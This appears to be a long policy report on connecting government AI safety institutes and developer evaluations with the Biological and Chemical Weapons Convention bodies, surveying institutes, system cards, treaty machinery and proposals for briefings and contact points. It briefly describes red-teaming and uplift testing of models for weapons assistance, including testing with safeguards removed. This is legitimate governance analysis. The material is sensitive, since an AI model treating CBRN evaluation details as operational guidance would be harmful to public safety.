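# Connecting AI safety institutes and developer evaluations with the biological and chemical weapons treaty bodies

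## Safety institutes, developer evaluations and the weapons treaty bodies

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, bans weapons that use disease-causing organisms or toxins. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, does the same for toxic chemicals. Since 2023, governments and AI companies have been testing whether AI systems could help someone make such weapons. Governments do this through offices known collectively as AI safety institutes. Companies test their own models and publish a summary at release. The people who serve the two treaties, in Geneva and The Hague, have no regular access to the results beyond what is published online.

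Researchers and diplomats have proposed connecting AI testers with the weapons treaty bodies through briefings to BWC meetings, findings shared with the treaties' staff, and joint rosters of experts who could explain what test results mean. Several of these arrangements have not been put into practice. Whether they are worth setting up depends first on what the testers and treaty bodies do and what information they already share.

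### The government testers

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI systems for dangerous capabilities. Kore and Dhawan write in *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* that the institutes also research AI risk and exchange information, and stress that most have no power to regulate. Britain started the first one. Its government set up a taskforce in April 2023 that later became the AI Safety Institute, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic promised to let it examine their models before release. The United States announced an institute that November, and Japan followed in early 2024. Kore and Dhawan also list a second wave in India, Canada, Germany, Brazil and Israel, though some of these institutes had only been announced when they wrote in 2025.

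Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, narrowed its work to risks with security implications, including the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons. AISI is the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates leading models, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. It relies on voluntary agreements with developers for access to those models, and that access was disrupted in September 2026. The press reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete, and AISI wrote that no organisation outside the US had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. In October, AI minister Kanishka Narayan announced that the institute was again testing the latest generation of models,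 including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Asked how long this would last, he said "you have to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

In three years, the American office has been renamed twice, from the US AI Safety Institute to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and then to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The last change follows a September 2026 order in which President Trump told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. The office is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for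 Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the office's tasks, which include voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of national security risks, such as those in biosecurity and chemical weapons. Another listed task is representing US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and any plan for an international briefing would have to accommodate that.

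By May 2026 the US office had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give it models with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can measure what the models can do when they don't refuse. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. But nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to heed the office, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* pointed out in July 2026. The article puts AISI's funding at almost six times the US office's and its staff at more than three times as large. It also reports that in June the administration stopped the office from publishing its model assessments. NIST nonetheless lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, so the halt may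 have exempted foreign models, begun after that assessment was published, or ended. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would soon answer directly to the White House.

The European Union, by contrast, put testing and regulation in the same office. Its AI Office, part of the European Commission, contains an AI Safety Unit and enforces the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. Of the three bodies, only the AI Office has real legal power over developers. It also has the most awkward position in relation to the treaties, because the EU is not a party to either convention, although all its member countries are.

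An international network connects these bodies. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US, which founded it in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The members mostly work on how to measure AI systems, as the new name suggests. When they met in Seoul in July 2026, they had just finished their first joint guidance, which AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises. The guidance advises outside evaluators on how to choose a test that fits the question, keep results comparable, draw out a model's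 full ability and log what happened.

In a companion piece from Seoul, Canada's institute argued that evaluators should be as open as they can about their aims and methods while withholding sensitive details, such as datasets on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear hazards. This principle covers public release. The network has no published rule for sharing more with a restricted audience, and no channel to either treaty body. Such a channel would be delicate because China and Russia belong to both conventions but are not in the network and do not take part in its discussions.

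### What developers test, and where they publish it

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do or help a person do, in this case in biology or chemistry relevant to weapons. Kore and Dhawan distinguish four kinds. An automated assessment gives the model a fixed set of tasks and scores its answers. In red-teaming, experts try to get the model to produce harmful output. Agent evaluations test systems that carry out long chains of steps with little supervision. The fourth kind measures uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with an AI system than with the resources they would otherwise have. In the cleanest design, researchers give two groups the same task, let only one use the AI system, and compare the results.

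DualChem is an example of an automated evaluation. Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI, built it in partnership with CAISSI and released it in October 2026. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, it has 600 questions on matters such as molecular design and synthesis, which experts selected and evaluators with doctorates reviewed. The questions are realistic but ambiguous in purpose, since the same procedure might yield a useful material or a harmful one. Scale tested roughly 30 models and recorded how often each answered and how often each was right. It keeps the questions private because a model trained on them would score well without having the skill. Scale's research lead said the aim was to learn how much uplift a novice gets from a model. DualChem can measure this only indirectly because it doesn't involve novices,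 and the gap between a model's score and the threat it poses is wide enough to need separate discussion.

Developers run tests of all four kinds on their own models and report the results in a system card, a document released with the model. Some companies call it a "model card" or "safety report". These documents come out often. Google issued a safety report with Gemini 4 Argon in the autumn of 2026 (Mowshowitz, *AI #190*), and by mid-November Mowshowitz had linked to a review of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (*AI #194*, 2026). System cards can also include findings by government testers. Transformer observed that the cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by AISI but none found by the American office.

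A diplomat's main public source on this work is the system card, which the developer writes. The developer also picks most of the tests, decides how much detail is safe to publish, and writes for customers, regulators and other researchers. Each card covers one model or model family at one point in time. Someone who wanted to know whether AI in general had made nerve agents easier to produce over the past year would have to read a dozen cards, with different tests and thresholds, and work out the answer alone.

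### The Biological Weapons Convention

The BWC has 189 states parties, meaning countries that have joined the treaty (Prior, 2026). They may not develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. Because the ban depends on purpose and applies whatever the agent's origin, a virus designed with an AI system for use as a weapon is as illegal as weaponised anthrax.

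The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has no inspectors. In the 1990s its members began negotiating a legally binding protocol to strengthen it, but the talks collapsed in 2001. One reason, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), was American concern that a proposed verification method would expose companies' proprietary information. The paper also notes that, without verification, the Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme while a member of the treaty, and the world learned of it from defectors. In place of inspections, the BWC has weaker measures. States are supposed to exchange yearly forms about their laboratories and disease outbreaks, but many never submit them. They can also consult one another about a suspicion or complain to the UN Security Council, where five countries hold a veto.

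States parties make decisions at two kinds of meeting. A Review Conference examines the whole treaty every five years and is next due in 2027. A shorter Meeting of States Parties takes place each year, and in 2026 it runs from 14 to 16 December. Since 2022, a Working Group has met between these meetings to negotiate measures to strengthen the treaty. It works by consensus, so a single state can hold up agreement.

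The Implementation Support Unit (ISU), a small United Nations office in Geneva, supports this work. It circulates drafts, posts documents, and helps delegates from poorer countries attend. *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026), a series of daily reports by the long-time observer Richard Guthrie, records that the ISU's sponsorship programme brought 33 experts from developing countries to the Working Group's August 2026 session, with money from five governments and the EU. For the session of 7–11 December, UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a secretary, a deputy secretary and a contact for side events, who make up nearly the whole unit. The ISU has no laboratory, scientific board, or mandate to judge whether a country or a technology is dangerous.

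### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The CWC also bans weapons by purpose, so it covers a newly invented poison even if no list mentions it. But its members set up an organisation to check on one another, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Its 193 states parties meet every year in a Conference, which TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague* describes as the OPCW's principal organ. The Conference elects an Executive Council of 41 countries. The Swiss diplomat Sabrina Dallafior has been Director-General since July 2026 and heads the permanent staff, the Technical Secretariat.

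Verification starts with each country's declaration to the OPCW, which must list any chemical weapons it holds and the industrial plants that make or use certain chemicals above set amounts. Inspectors then visit plants to check them against the declarations. India's *Agenda Item 13* (2025), a statement on the budget, reports that the OPCW planned 210 of these industry inspections for 2026 and 241, the level before the pandemic, for 2027. A state party that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection, and the Secretariat can send a fact-finding mission after an alleged attack. Wasil and colleagues recount that Syria lost some of its rights under the treaty after it used chemical weapons and failed to comply with OPCW inspections.

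Each member must also have a National Authority, a domestic office that collects declarations from industry, receives inspectors and acts as the OPCW's contact. Britain's is in the energy ministry, which is why the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero published the UK's November 2026 speech to the Conference as *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*. The National Authority is the existing channel for sending the OPCW an AI finding.

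The OPCW gets scientific advice through its Scientific Advisory Board. The board's 25 experts advise the Director-General in a personal capacity, not on behalf of the governments that nominated them. The OPCW has sought such advice on AI, among other subjects.

However, Dallafior told the members on 23 November 2026 that the organisation lacked a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because of missing payments from the United States (Deutsch, 2026, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*). Work to destroy banned munitions in Syria may have to pause. TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026) reports that she asked every division of the Secretariat to halt operational activities from 1 December while the Secretariat reviews its plans for 2027.

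The OPCW budget in the table is the figure its Director-General reported to member states. The OPCW staff total and the BWC costs are order-of-magnitude figures, not official totals.

| | BWC | CWC |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent staff | A handful in the ISU; UNODA lists three officials for the December 2026 session | Roughly 500 in the OPCW's Technical Secretariat, inspectors included |
| Yearly budget | Low millions of US dollars, which states parties share | €83 million, a quarter of it unpaid in November 2026, according to Deutsch |
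| Legal powers | None to inspect or to demand information; states consult one another or go to the UN Security Council | Compulsory declarations, routine and challenge inspections, fact-finding missions |
| Scientific advice | No standing body; a mechanism is under negotiation | Scientific Advisory Board of 25 experts |

### The gap between them

Nobody who holds test results has a duty to report them to the treaty bodies. CAISI's task list has it coordinate with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and with the intelligence agencies, but includes no treaty organisation. AISI works under voluntary agreements with companies. A developer in Europe must submit its risk assessments to the AI Office, which has no instruction to pass them to the treaty bodies in Geneva or The Hague. The treaties do not require such reporting either. The CWC's declarations cover chemicals and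 chemical plants, not AI models. The complaint procedures do not fit, because finding that a commercial chatbot gives a beginner useful help with weapons is not evidence that any country has violated a treaty.

The treaty bodies could not test leading models themselves. Proper testing takes specialists in both AI and weapons science, and often a version of the model without its safeguards, which only the developer can supply. The ISU has neither the people nor the mandate for this. The OPCW has chemists and inspectors, but no agreements with AI companies and, this winter, barely enough money for its existing work. In September AISI, a well-funded agency of a close American ally, lost access to a new model at Washington's request, so the OPCW, whose 193 members include Russia and China, should not expect to be given access.

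The first reason for a link is that more than 150 of the BWC's states parties have no seat in the institutes' network, either directly or through the EU. These countries must still keep biological weapons out of the hands of people on their territory, and they have a vote on how the treaty responds to new technology. They now decide on the basis of system cards and news reports. The people closest to the treaty think this matters. Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, who chairs the Working Group, opened its August session with recent reports of AI-designed viruses and warned of a gap between such capabilities and the collective ability to understand and govern them. Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, written for the UN's disarmament research institute, argues that measures to strengthen the BWC must cover risks from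 AI. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) says the treaty's future depends on whether prevention can match the pace of biological innovation. The treaty's members are already debating AI, most of them without the best evidence, though this doesn't prove that a briefing would change a decision in Geneva.

The opposing view is that national channels suffice. Every government with an institute in the network belongs to both treaties and can tell the other members whatever it sees fit. Britain did something like this in November, when its delegation told the OPCW's Conference that AI could change the nature and prevalence of the chemical threat. The remedies are also mostly national. A government can press a developer to fix a model before release, or warn its own police and health services, faster than a treaty body can agree on an agenda. Lewis (2026),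 in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, goes further and calls the demand for an international agreement on AI and biological weapons "disconnected from reality". But Lewis is criticising a negotiated limit on AI, and a briefing would require much less of states. The national route is probably better for urgent findings, and a treaty channel would add little. The national route works less well for countries with no institute and no ally that shares findings with them, since what they hear depends on what the testing governments choose to say. The British statement is a fair example, since it names AI as a danger but includes no test result that another delegation could examine.

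## What has been proposed, and by whom

Since early 2025, researchers, campaigners and the US government have suggested ways to bring AI into the work of the weapons treaties. None of the texts described below proposes that an AI safety institute report its test results to the BWC's members, the ISU or the OPCW, but several propose parts of that arrangement. For example, one author wants AI companies to open formal channels to the OPCW but gives the institutes no role, while a workshop about the institutes recommended contact points at other international organisations. These ideas have so far produced meetings and documents, but no regular channel.

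### Sending test results to the treaty bodies

The most direct request appeared in the online magazine Tech Policy Press in April 2026. *The World Has Arms Control Regimes, But AI Companies Are Not Answering* (Sofi, 2026) begins with an Anthropic job advertisement for a policy manager for chemical weapons and explosives, who would design tests of what its Claude models can do in those fields and respond when users' queries became alarming. OpenAI reportedly advertised a similar post for biological and chemical risks. Sofi, a policy researcher at Virginia Tech, compares these employees to a treaty body's verification officers, except that they answer to a board and a chief executive rather than to governments. The OPCW has the expertise but cannot make a company in San Francisco hand over its test results.

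Sofi asks policymakers to require every developer to submit its evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks to an outside body with the expertise to assess them. Sofi also calls for permanent, formal channels between developers and institutions such as the OPCW.

The case for compulsion draws on Anthropic's reasoning. In February 2026 the company dropped a commitment to pause development if it could not show adequate safety measures, explaining that such promises don't work when competitors won't match them. Sofi expects competition to undermine other voluntary arrangements too. That is plausible for a pause, because a company that pauses loses customers to rivals. Sending a test report to The Hague would put a company at much less of a competitive disadvantage, so Anthropic's change of policy is weak evidence about whether developers would send one voluntarily.

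Sofi doesn't name the outside body. The OPCW could assess a finding about nerve agents but not one about a virus, and the ISU has no staff to assess either. The safety institutes are obvious candidates, but Sofi overlooks them when writing that the companies' weapons specialists have no government counterparts with comparable technical expertise. Sofi's more useful complaint is that developers publish tests of whether a model could help cause a pandemic but don't usually say whether it could help with a chemical attack. If that is right, the OPCW learns less from system cards than the BWC's members do, and has more to gain from a direct channel.

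In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) give AI safety institutes a role. The paper, written for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, is about open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify and which the developer cannot recall. Since people can run these models in countries that have no AI industry, the authors want governments to assess the risks in similar ways.

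They also want specialists in fields such as chemical weapons to work with the institutes permanently, not just as occasional consultants. They illustrate the need with two reports on AI and biology, one from the US National Academies and one from the research organisation RAND. The Academies concentrated on specialised tools for designing proteins and other biological parts, while RAND mostly examined general-purpose language models. Both concluded that AI could not yet create a biological threat without substantial human expertise, but RAND's warning was much more urgent. Policymakers who read only one report would form different ideas of what to do depending on which one they read. To resolve such differences, they suggest that institutes build something like the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board. They also offer the ISU as a model, although it has no scientific board.

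Governments could also, or instead, pair the institutes with intelligence and biosecurity agencies. An institute would then see classified data and act as a "trusted intermediary", turning sensitive findings into guidance for international use without exposing the vulnerabilities behind them. Of these proposals, this comes closest to a restricted report from an institute, but the authors don't say who would receive it.

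In a later passage on international coordination, Özcan and colleagues suggest that the OPCW could support information sharing, develop common benchmarks and bring together AI researchers and experts from its member countries. They suggest the same for the UN BioRisk Working Group, which is separate from the BWC's Working Group. The paper therefore identifies a sender of information and a possible recipient, but doesn't propose a link between them. It predates the OPCW's cash crisis, which leaves the organisation poorly placed to develop tests for AI systems.

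### Contact points and shared warnings

Experts from the institutes joined the discussion at a workshop in Paris on 11 February 2025. The workshop was an official side event of the AI Action Summit, and RAND and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) titled it "AI Safety Institutes and AIxBio Governance". AIxBio stands for the convergence of AI and biology. According to RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures*, about 25 experts from government, industry and research filled in questionnaires beforehand, then discussed risk thresholds, research priorities and ways of working together.

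The participants proposed eight actions, without assigning them to particular governments. One was to identify "focal points" for cooperation between sectors through organisations such as the World Health Organization and UN institutes. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) would fit that description, and it already works with BWC delegates. The two treaty bodies don't fit it well, since the OPCW is independent of the UN and the ISU is an office that services a treaty. The participants also recommended international safety standards and flexible "coalitions of the willing", meaning groups that act without universal agreement. Such coalitions would avoid the BWC's consensus rule but would leave out some of the countries that know least about the test results.

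*Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues, 2025) describes two further requests from workshop participants that bear on a treaty channel. Participants wanted AI and biosecurity specialists to share more information, with privacy protections, to spot threats early. They also favoured "if–then" thresholds, under which a specific, measurable hazard triggers a response agreed in advance. Hypothetically, if a model helped beginners complete a particular laboratory step, governments would tighten controls on the materials for it. A diplomat who received such a result would at least know what response it was meant to trigger. But the participants came from advanced industrial economies, so most of the BWC's membership had no part in the discussion.

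NTI reports that the institutes' own experts saw value in something more technical, a comprehensive research agenda on safeguards for biological AI, and agreed that outside organisations could help with it. Participants also discussed expanding the institutes' network and bringing institutes into the AIxBio Global Forum, a group of experts and policymakers that NTI set up in 2024, but neither step would bring the institutes into treaty meetings. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, also focuses on the institutes' network. It recommends that members decide what kinds of information to share with one another and develop ways to share it.

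A more international group addressed contact points ten months after Paris. INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025), which circulated at the BWC in December, contains 20 recommendations. INHR is a US-registered organisation with a branch in Geneva. INHR and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, run a dialogue on military AI among retired generals, diplomats and other specialists from 13 countries, including China, India, Russia and the US. The dialogue's working group on AI and biology, formed in May 2024, met other experts in Geneva and Shanghai during 2025.

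Four of the recommendations could contribute to a treaty channel:

- Item 13 asks each government to create or designate an official technical contact point between its national security bodies, its health security and disease control bodies, and its AI security institutions.
- Item 17 asks governments to consider a "process or mechanism" that would give BWC states parties expert and scientific support on the weapons risks of AI and other emerging technologies.
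- Item 19 asks for an official technical contact point on AI and biology for dealings between governments.
- Item 20 asks governments to set up permanent international sharing of information about AI-related biological threats, in support of counter-terrorism and international security.

A government that carried out all four items would have most of what it needs. Its institute could pass a finding to the national contact point, which could send it to counterparts abroad, and the BWC's experts could explain it to countries that lack specialists. INHR does not spell out this combination. Item 20 also refers to "threats", a word that fits intelligence on terrorist groups at least as well as it fits the results of a model test. The heading above items 17 to 20 mentions both chemical and biological threats, but none of the items mentions the OPCW. The omission may not matter much for contact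 points, because every CWC member must already have a National Authority.

Other items would give more countries something to share. INHR wants governments to make testing for the most dangerous capabilities routine, and to run or oversee red-teaming exercises. It warns testers not to confirm a suspected danger in the laboratory if doing so could create a dangerous organism or molecule, and suggests safe substitute experiments. It also wants governments to share good practice on standardised tests, including tests of how AI models work with robots and other tools.

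Fourteen organisations endorsed the recommendations, including a biosecurity centre at Tianjin University, a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, St Petersburg State University, the United Services Institution of India and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. The Chinese and Russian endorsements are encouraging because both countries are outside the institutes' network and would have to accept a channel to the BWC. But universities and research centres don't speak for their governments, and the text includes a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily reflect the views of everyone in the dialogue. The mild wording probably also helped to win wide support, since a government complies with item 17 once it has "considered" a mechanism.

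### Requests to the treaties' members

UNIDIR collected advice from four specialists around the end of 2025, while BWC delegates were negotiating the text of the Working Group's report. UNIDIR's *Panelists' Recommendations* include two on the proposed BWC science mechanism, the standing advisory arrangement that the Working Group is negotiating. Cassidy Nelson wanted states parties to establish it and have it review AI and the life sciences first. Nelson wrote that "AI model updates happen in weeks, while our diplomatic cycles take years", so states should not spend another year choosing the body's subject after setting it up. Sana Zakaria wanted the mechanism to report promptly and openly on new technology, including AI tools for biological design, so that countries could find gaps in their own controls and ask for help.

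Zakaria's request comes closest to a regular briefing. Zakaria also helped write RAND's report on the Paris workshop and so knew of the institutes, but they don't appear in the UNIDIR recommendation. Neither panellist says where the mechanism would get its evidence about AI. In February 2024, the IAP, a network of science academies, hosted a trial meeting on AI in Trieste, where 38 specialists from 32 countries learned a good deal from published research. The mechanism's experts could do the same, but they could not learn the results of unpublished tests that way.

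Geoffrey Otim proposed a BWC-aligned "AI-Biodesign Safety Framework". It would set common expectations for the filters that block dangerous requests, who may use riskier tools, what developers should do, and what auditors should check. The proposal is close to a request for common test standards under the treaty. But the BWC has no one to carry out audits, and Otim doesn't say whether the AI safety institutes should do it. The fourth panellist, Julius Trajano, focused on training Southeast Asian laboratories to protect their equipment and genetic data from cyberattack.

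Nelson made two further suggestions that might make the subject more attractive to delegations. States could count cloud computing and secure access to AI models as a form of the scientific assistance that the BWC promises its members, which would give poorer countries a practical benefit. They could also extend codes of conduct for biologists to AI engineers, who often have no training in biosecurity. None of this advice took effect in 2025. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), procedural deadlocks prevented the Working Group from formally adopting a final substantive report that year.

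At the OPCW's Conference of November 2025, Kiyaei and Roul (2025) spoke for the CWC Coalition, which represents civil-society organisations. Emad Kiyaei belongs to AiXist, a consortium on AI and existential risks, and Animesh Roul heads a research society in New Delhi. In *Statement on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, they asked the OPCW and its members to use AI in verification, agree on norms for AI in the chemical industry, and include civil society in the OPCW's work on AI and fund its participation. They also asked for more transparency about military and autonomous AI systems.

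The statement also includes a request for "transparent sharing of AI tools and findings". The accompanying explanation concerns open research on AI applications that could help the OPCW do its job, rather than test results. The statement doesn't mention safety institutes or evaluations of commercial models. It does describe an April 2024 meeting where OPCW officials discussed AI with IBM, Google DeepMind, Accenture and academic experts, so talking to a leading developer would not be new for the organisation.

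### A standing forum outside the treaties

The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, a research centre in California, wants a permanent place for AI developers and weapons experts to meet. On 8 and 9 April 2026 it brought more than 100 people to Asilomar, where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA. According to the centre's *CNS Organizes Iconic Asilomar Conference on AI and WMD*, the participants included people from US national laboratories, several foreign ministries, universities and industry. UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, gave the keynote speech.

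In *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) call for a standing forum in which developers and outside security experts would jointly decide which new capabilities need closer scrutiny or limits. They argue that companies may notice a new capability first, but that judging whether it creates a real danger takes people who understand weapons and conflict. In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) include governments in the proposed forum as well.

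In June, the conference's secretariat, made up of five of the centre's authors, published seven principles in *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026). Under the fourth, developers should assess new capabilities before release, consider whether these make weapons easier to acquire or use, and support stronger oversight as the risks grow. They would not have to give the results to anyone. The sixth calls for international cooperation in line with treaties such as the BWC. The principles leave out chemical weapons, so a forum built on this plan would not serve the OPCW even if it succeeded.

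Shaw and colleagues say they want to strengthen the existing treaties, not sidestep them, but they doubt that the treaties can deal with AI quickly. They point to the 2026 review of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, where negotiators deleted every reference to AI from the draft final document and still failed to agree on the document. An outside forum could move faster because no country would have a veto. For the same reason, its conclusions would bind no one, and BWC delegates could ignore them. They also accept that a process dominated by powerful Western countries and rich companies would lack legitimacy.

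Whether such a forum is missing depends on what it should do. NTI's AIxBio Global Forum already brings experts and policymakers together on biology, and participants in Paris wanted the institutes to join it. The Asilomar plan would add nuclear weapons and, more ambitiously, joint judgements about which capabilities to restrict. The plan seems to have some support. Shaw and colleagues report that several leading AI companies and multiple states, without naming them, have endorsed the need for a continuing process. The centre plans a second conference for April 2027 with UNIDIR and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab.

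### What governments have asked for

The best-known government proposal on AI and the BWC would use AI to check whether countries comply. On 23 September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the treaty "by pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Such a system might, for instance, search trade records and scientific publications for signs of a secret weapons programme. Sharing model tests would serve a different purpose, by showing the treaty's members what AI systems can help people do, so a country could reasonably support either idea and oppose the other.

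The speech surprised arms control specialists because the US had been reluctant to discuss verification since the protocol talks collapsed in 2001. The Russian presidential spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called the idea "brilliant", and Responsible Statecraft described his endorsement as unusually direct. At the General Assembly's disarmament committee, the US encouraged other countries to join the initiative, according to SIPRI.

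The US gave few details. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a blog post by someone with 29 years' experience of BWC meetings, notes that Trump spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on the subject and that the White House issued no plan. The US did not submit a working paper to the Working Group in December, but it held a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December. There, Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, listed possible uses of AI, including helping countries complete their yearly BWC forms, flagging worrying research and screening orders for synthetic DNA. He discussed verification at the end of his speech but didn't connect it with AI.

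Before that event, Fluegel (2025) argued in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* that diplomats should worry less about the technical details and use the political opening. Fluegel doubted that AI could solve the verification problem, but thought the US might agree to provide AI tools that help poorer countries with biomedical research and with their BWC forms, since this would also promote American technology. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* similarly argues that AI cannot create a verification system that states haven't agreed to, but could help them collect, compare and interpret the information they already exchange.

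This advice was sensible when Fluegel gave it, but the December meetings weakened the case for optimism. DiNanno's speech added little, and Russia's praise did not lead to cooperation. The Trench reports that Russia blocked the agenda of that month's Meeting of States Parties, which closed after one day.

The US initiative has not brought American test results to Geneva either. The Trench lists speakers at the December event from the departments of State, War, Health and Human Services, and Energy, but none from Commerce, which houses NIST and its AI testing office. Someone from a non-governmental organisation asked how states could make sure that AI-assisted verification works, and the speakers avoided the question. An institute such as the NIST office could help answer it by measuring how often a verification tool is wrong. Those measurements would be useful to the BWC, but they would not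 show whether a chatbot can help someone make a weapon.

Others besides the US government have also proposed using AI as a tool. The first request in the civil-society statement to the OPCW is to use it for verification, and Nelson suggested that BWC members practise using AI and open sources to detect a simulated violation. Shaw and colleagues suggest that OPCW inspectors could use digital replicas of sites to prepare for visits. Delegates who hear a proposal about AI and the treaties may therefore assume it is about verification, so anyone who wants briefings on model tests will have to explain the difference at the start.

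Britain would be a natural country to propose such briefings, since it has a leading institute and often submits papers to the BWC. None of the British papers from 2023 to 2025 in CBW Events' catalogue mentions the institute in its title. This is weak evidence, because a paper may discuss the institute without naming it in the title, and the catalogue is incomplete. The catalogue lists British papers from August 2023 and August 2024 on scientific advances relevant to the treaty. Britain could add AISI's published findings to another paper of this kind without creating a new institution, which makes this the simplest option for any government with an institute.

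China, Brazil or an EU country may have made a relevant request in another paper, so the titles of the British papers are not evidence of what governments in general have requested. Ambassador Meyer warned about AI in August as chair of the Working Group, so the warning was not a Brazilian proposal.

### How close the requests come

The table gives the nearest request of each type and shows whether it names a safety institute and a treaty body.

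| Type of request | Nearest request | Names an institute? | Names a treaty body? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefing | No request for an institute to brief a treaty meeting. Zakaria, on the UNIDIR panel, wants prompt reports to BWC members | No | Yes, the proposed BWC science mechanism |
| Shared findings, from developers | Sofi wants developers to submit CBRN tests to an outside body and open channels to the OPCW | No | Yes, the OPCW |
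| Shared findings, from institutes | Özcan and colleagues want institutes to turn sensitive findings into international guidance | Yes | Not as the recipient |
| Contact point | INHR wants official contact points within and between governments | Yes, as "national AI security institutions" | Not in these items |
| Contact point | RAND reports a request for focal points through the WHO and UN institutes | Only in the workshop's title | No |
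| Joint expert roster | No request for one. Özcan and colleagues suggest that the OPCW could pool experts from its members | Not in that passage | Yes, the OPCW |
| Standing forum | Shaw and colleagues want developers, governments and security experts to meet regularly | No | The BWC, as a treaty to strengthen |
| Common test standards | Özcan and colleagues suggest this work for the institutes' network and, separately, for the OPCW | Yes | Yes, the OPCW |

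The joint roster is the least developed proposal. Özcan and colleagues mention pooling experts in half a sentence, alongside money, tools and data, and don't say who would choose the experts or what they would be allowed to see. The proposal for common test standards comes closest to naming both the AI safety institutes and the treaty bodies, but Özcan and colleagues don't explain how the institutes' network and the OPCW would divide the work.

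Most of these texts address governments or policymakers in general, which is reasonable. An institute works for its government, and the ISU and the OPCW take instructions from states parties, so neither side could set up a permanent channel at a think tank's request. The proposals still lack a government willing to sponsor them. INHR's list is the most convenient starting point for a sponsor because it already has Chinese, Russian, Indian and American endorsers, but the sponsor would have to add that the information governments share should include model test results.

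## Turning an evaluation result into evidence a treaty body can use

A government that sponsored a channel would have to decide what to send through it. A score of 60% on a biology test means little to a delegate who doesn't know how hard the questions are or whether a higher score makes an attack more likely. Someone has to work out what the result shows about weapons, and then which treaty duty it concerns.

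No test covers all of the weapons risk. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads the organisation's research on AI and biotechnology, describes getting information out of a model as one small step on a long path. An attacker would also have to obtain materials, make and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. Testing the whole path is very hard, so researchers test parts of it in what Guerra calls "snapshots", some of which are much better evidence than others.

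### What each kind of test can show

Question sets are the easiest tests to repeat, but they give the weakest evidence of danger. The non-profit SecureBio built a well-known one, the Virology Capabilities Test, from 322 questions about laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, three dozen leading experts who answered portions of it averaged 22%, while recent models scored between 55% and 61%. Beginners who used models to answer the questions scored only 28%, about half what the models scored alone, so a model's score is a poor guide to what a person can do with it.

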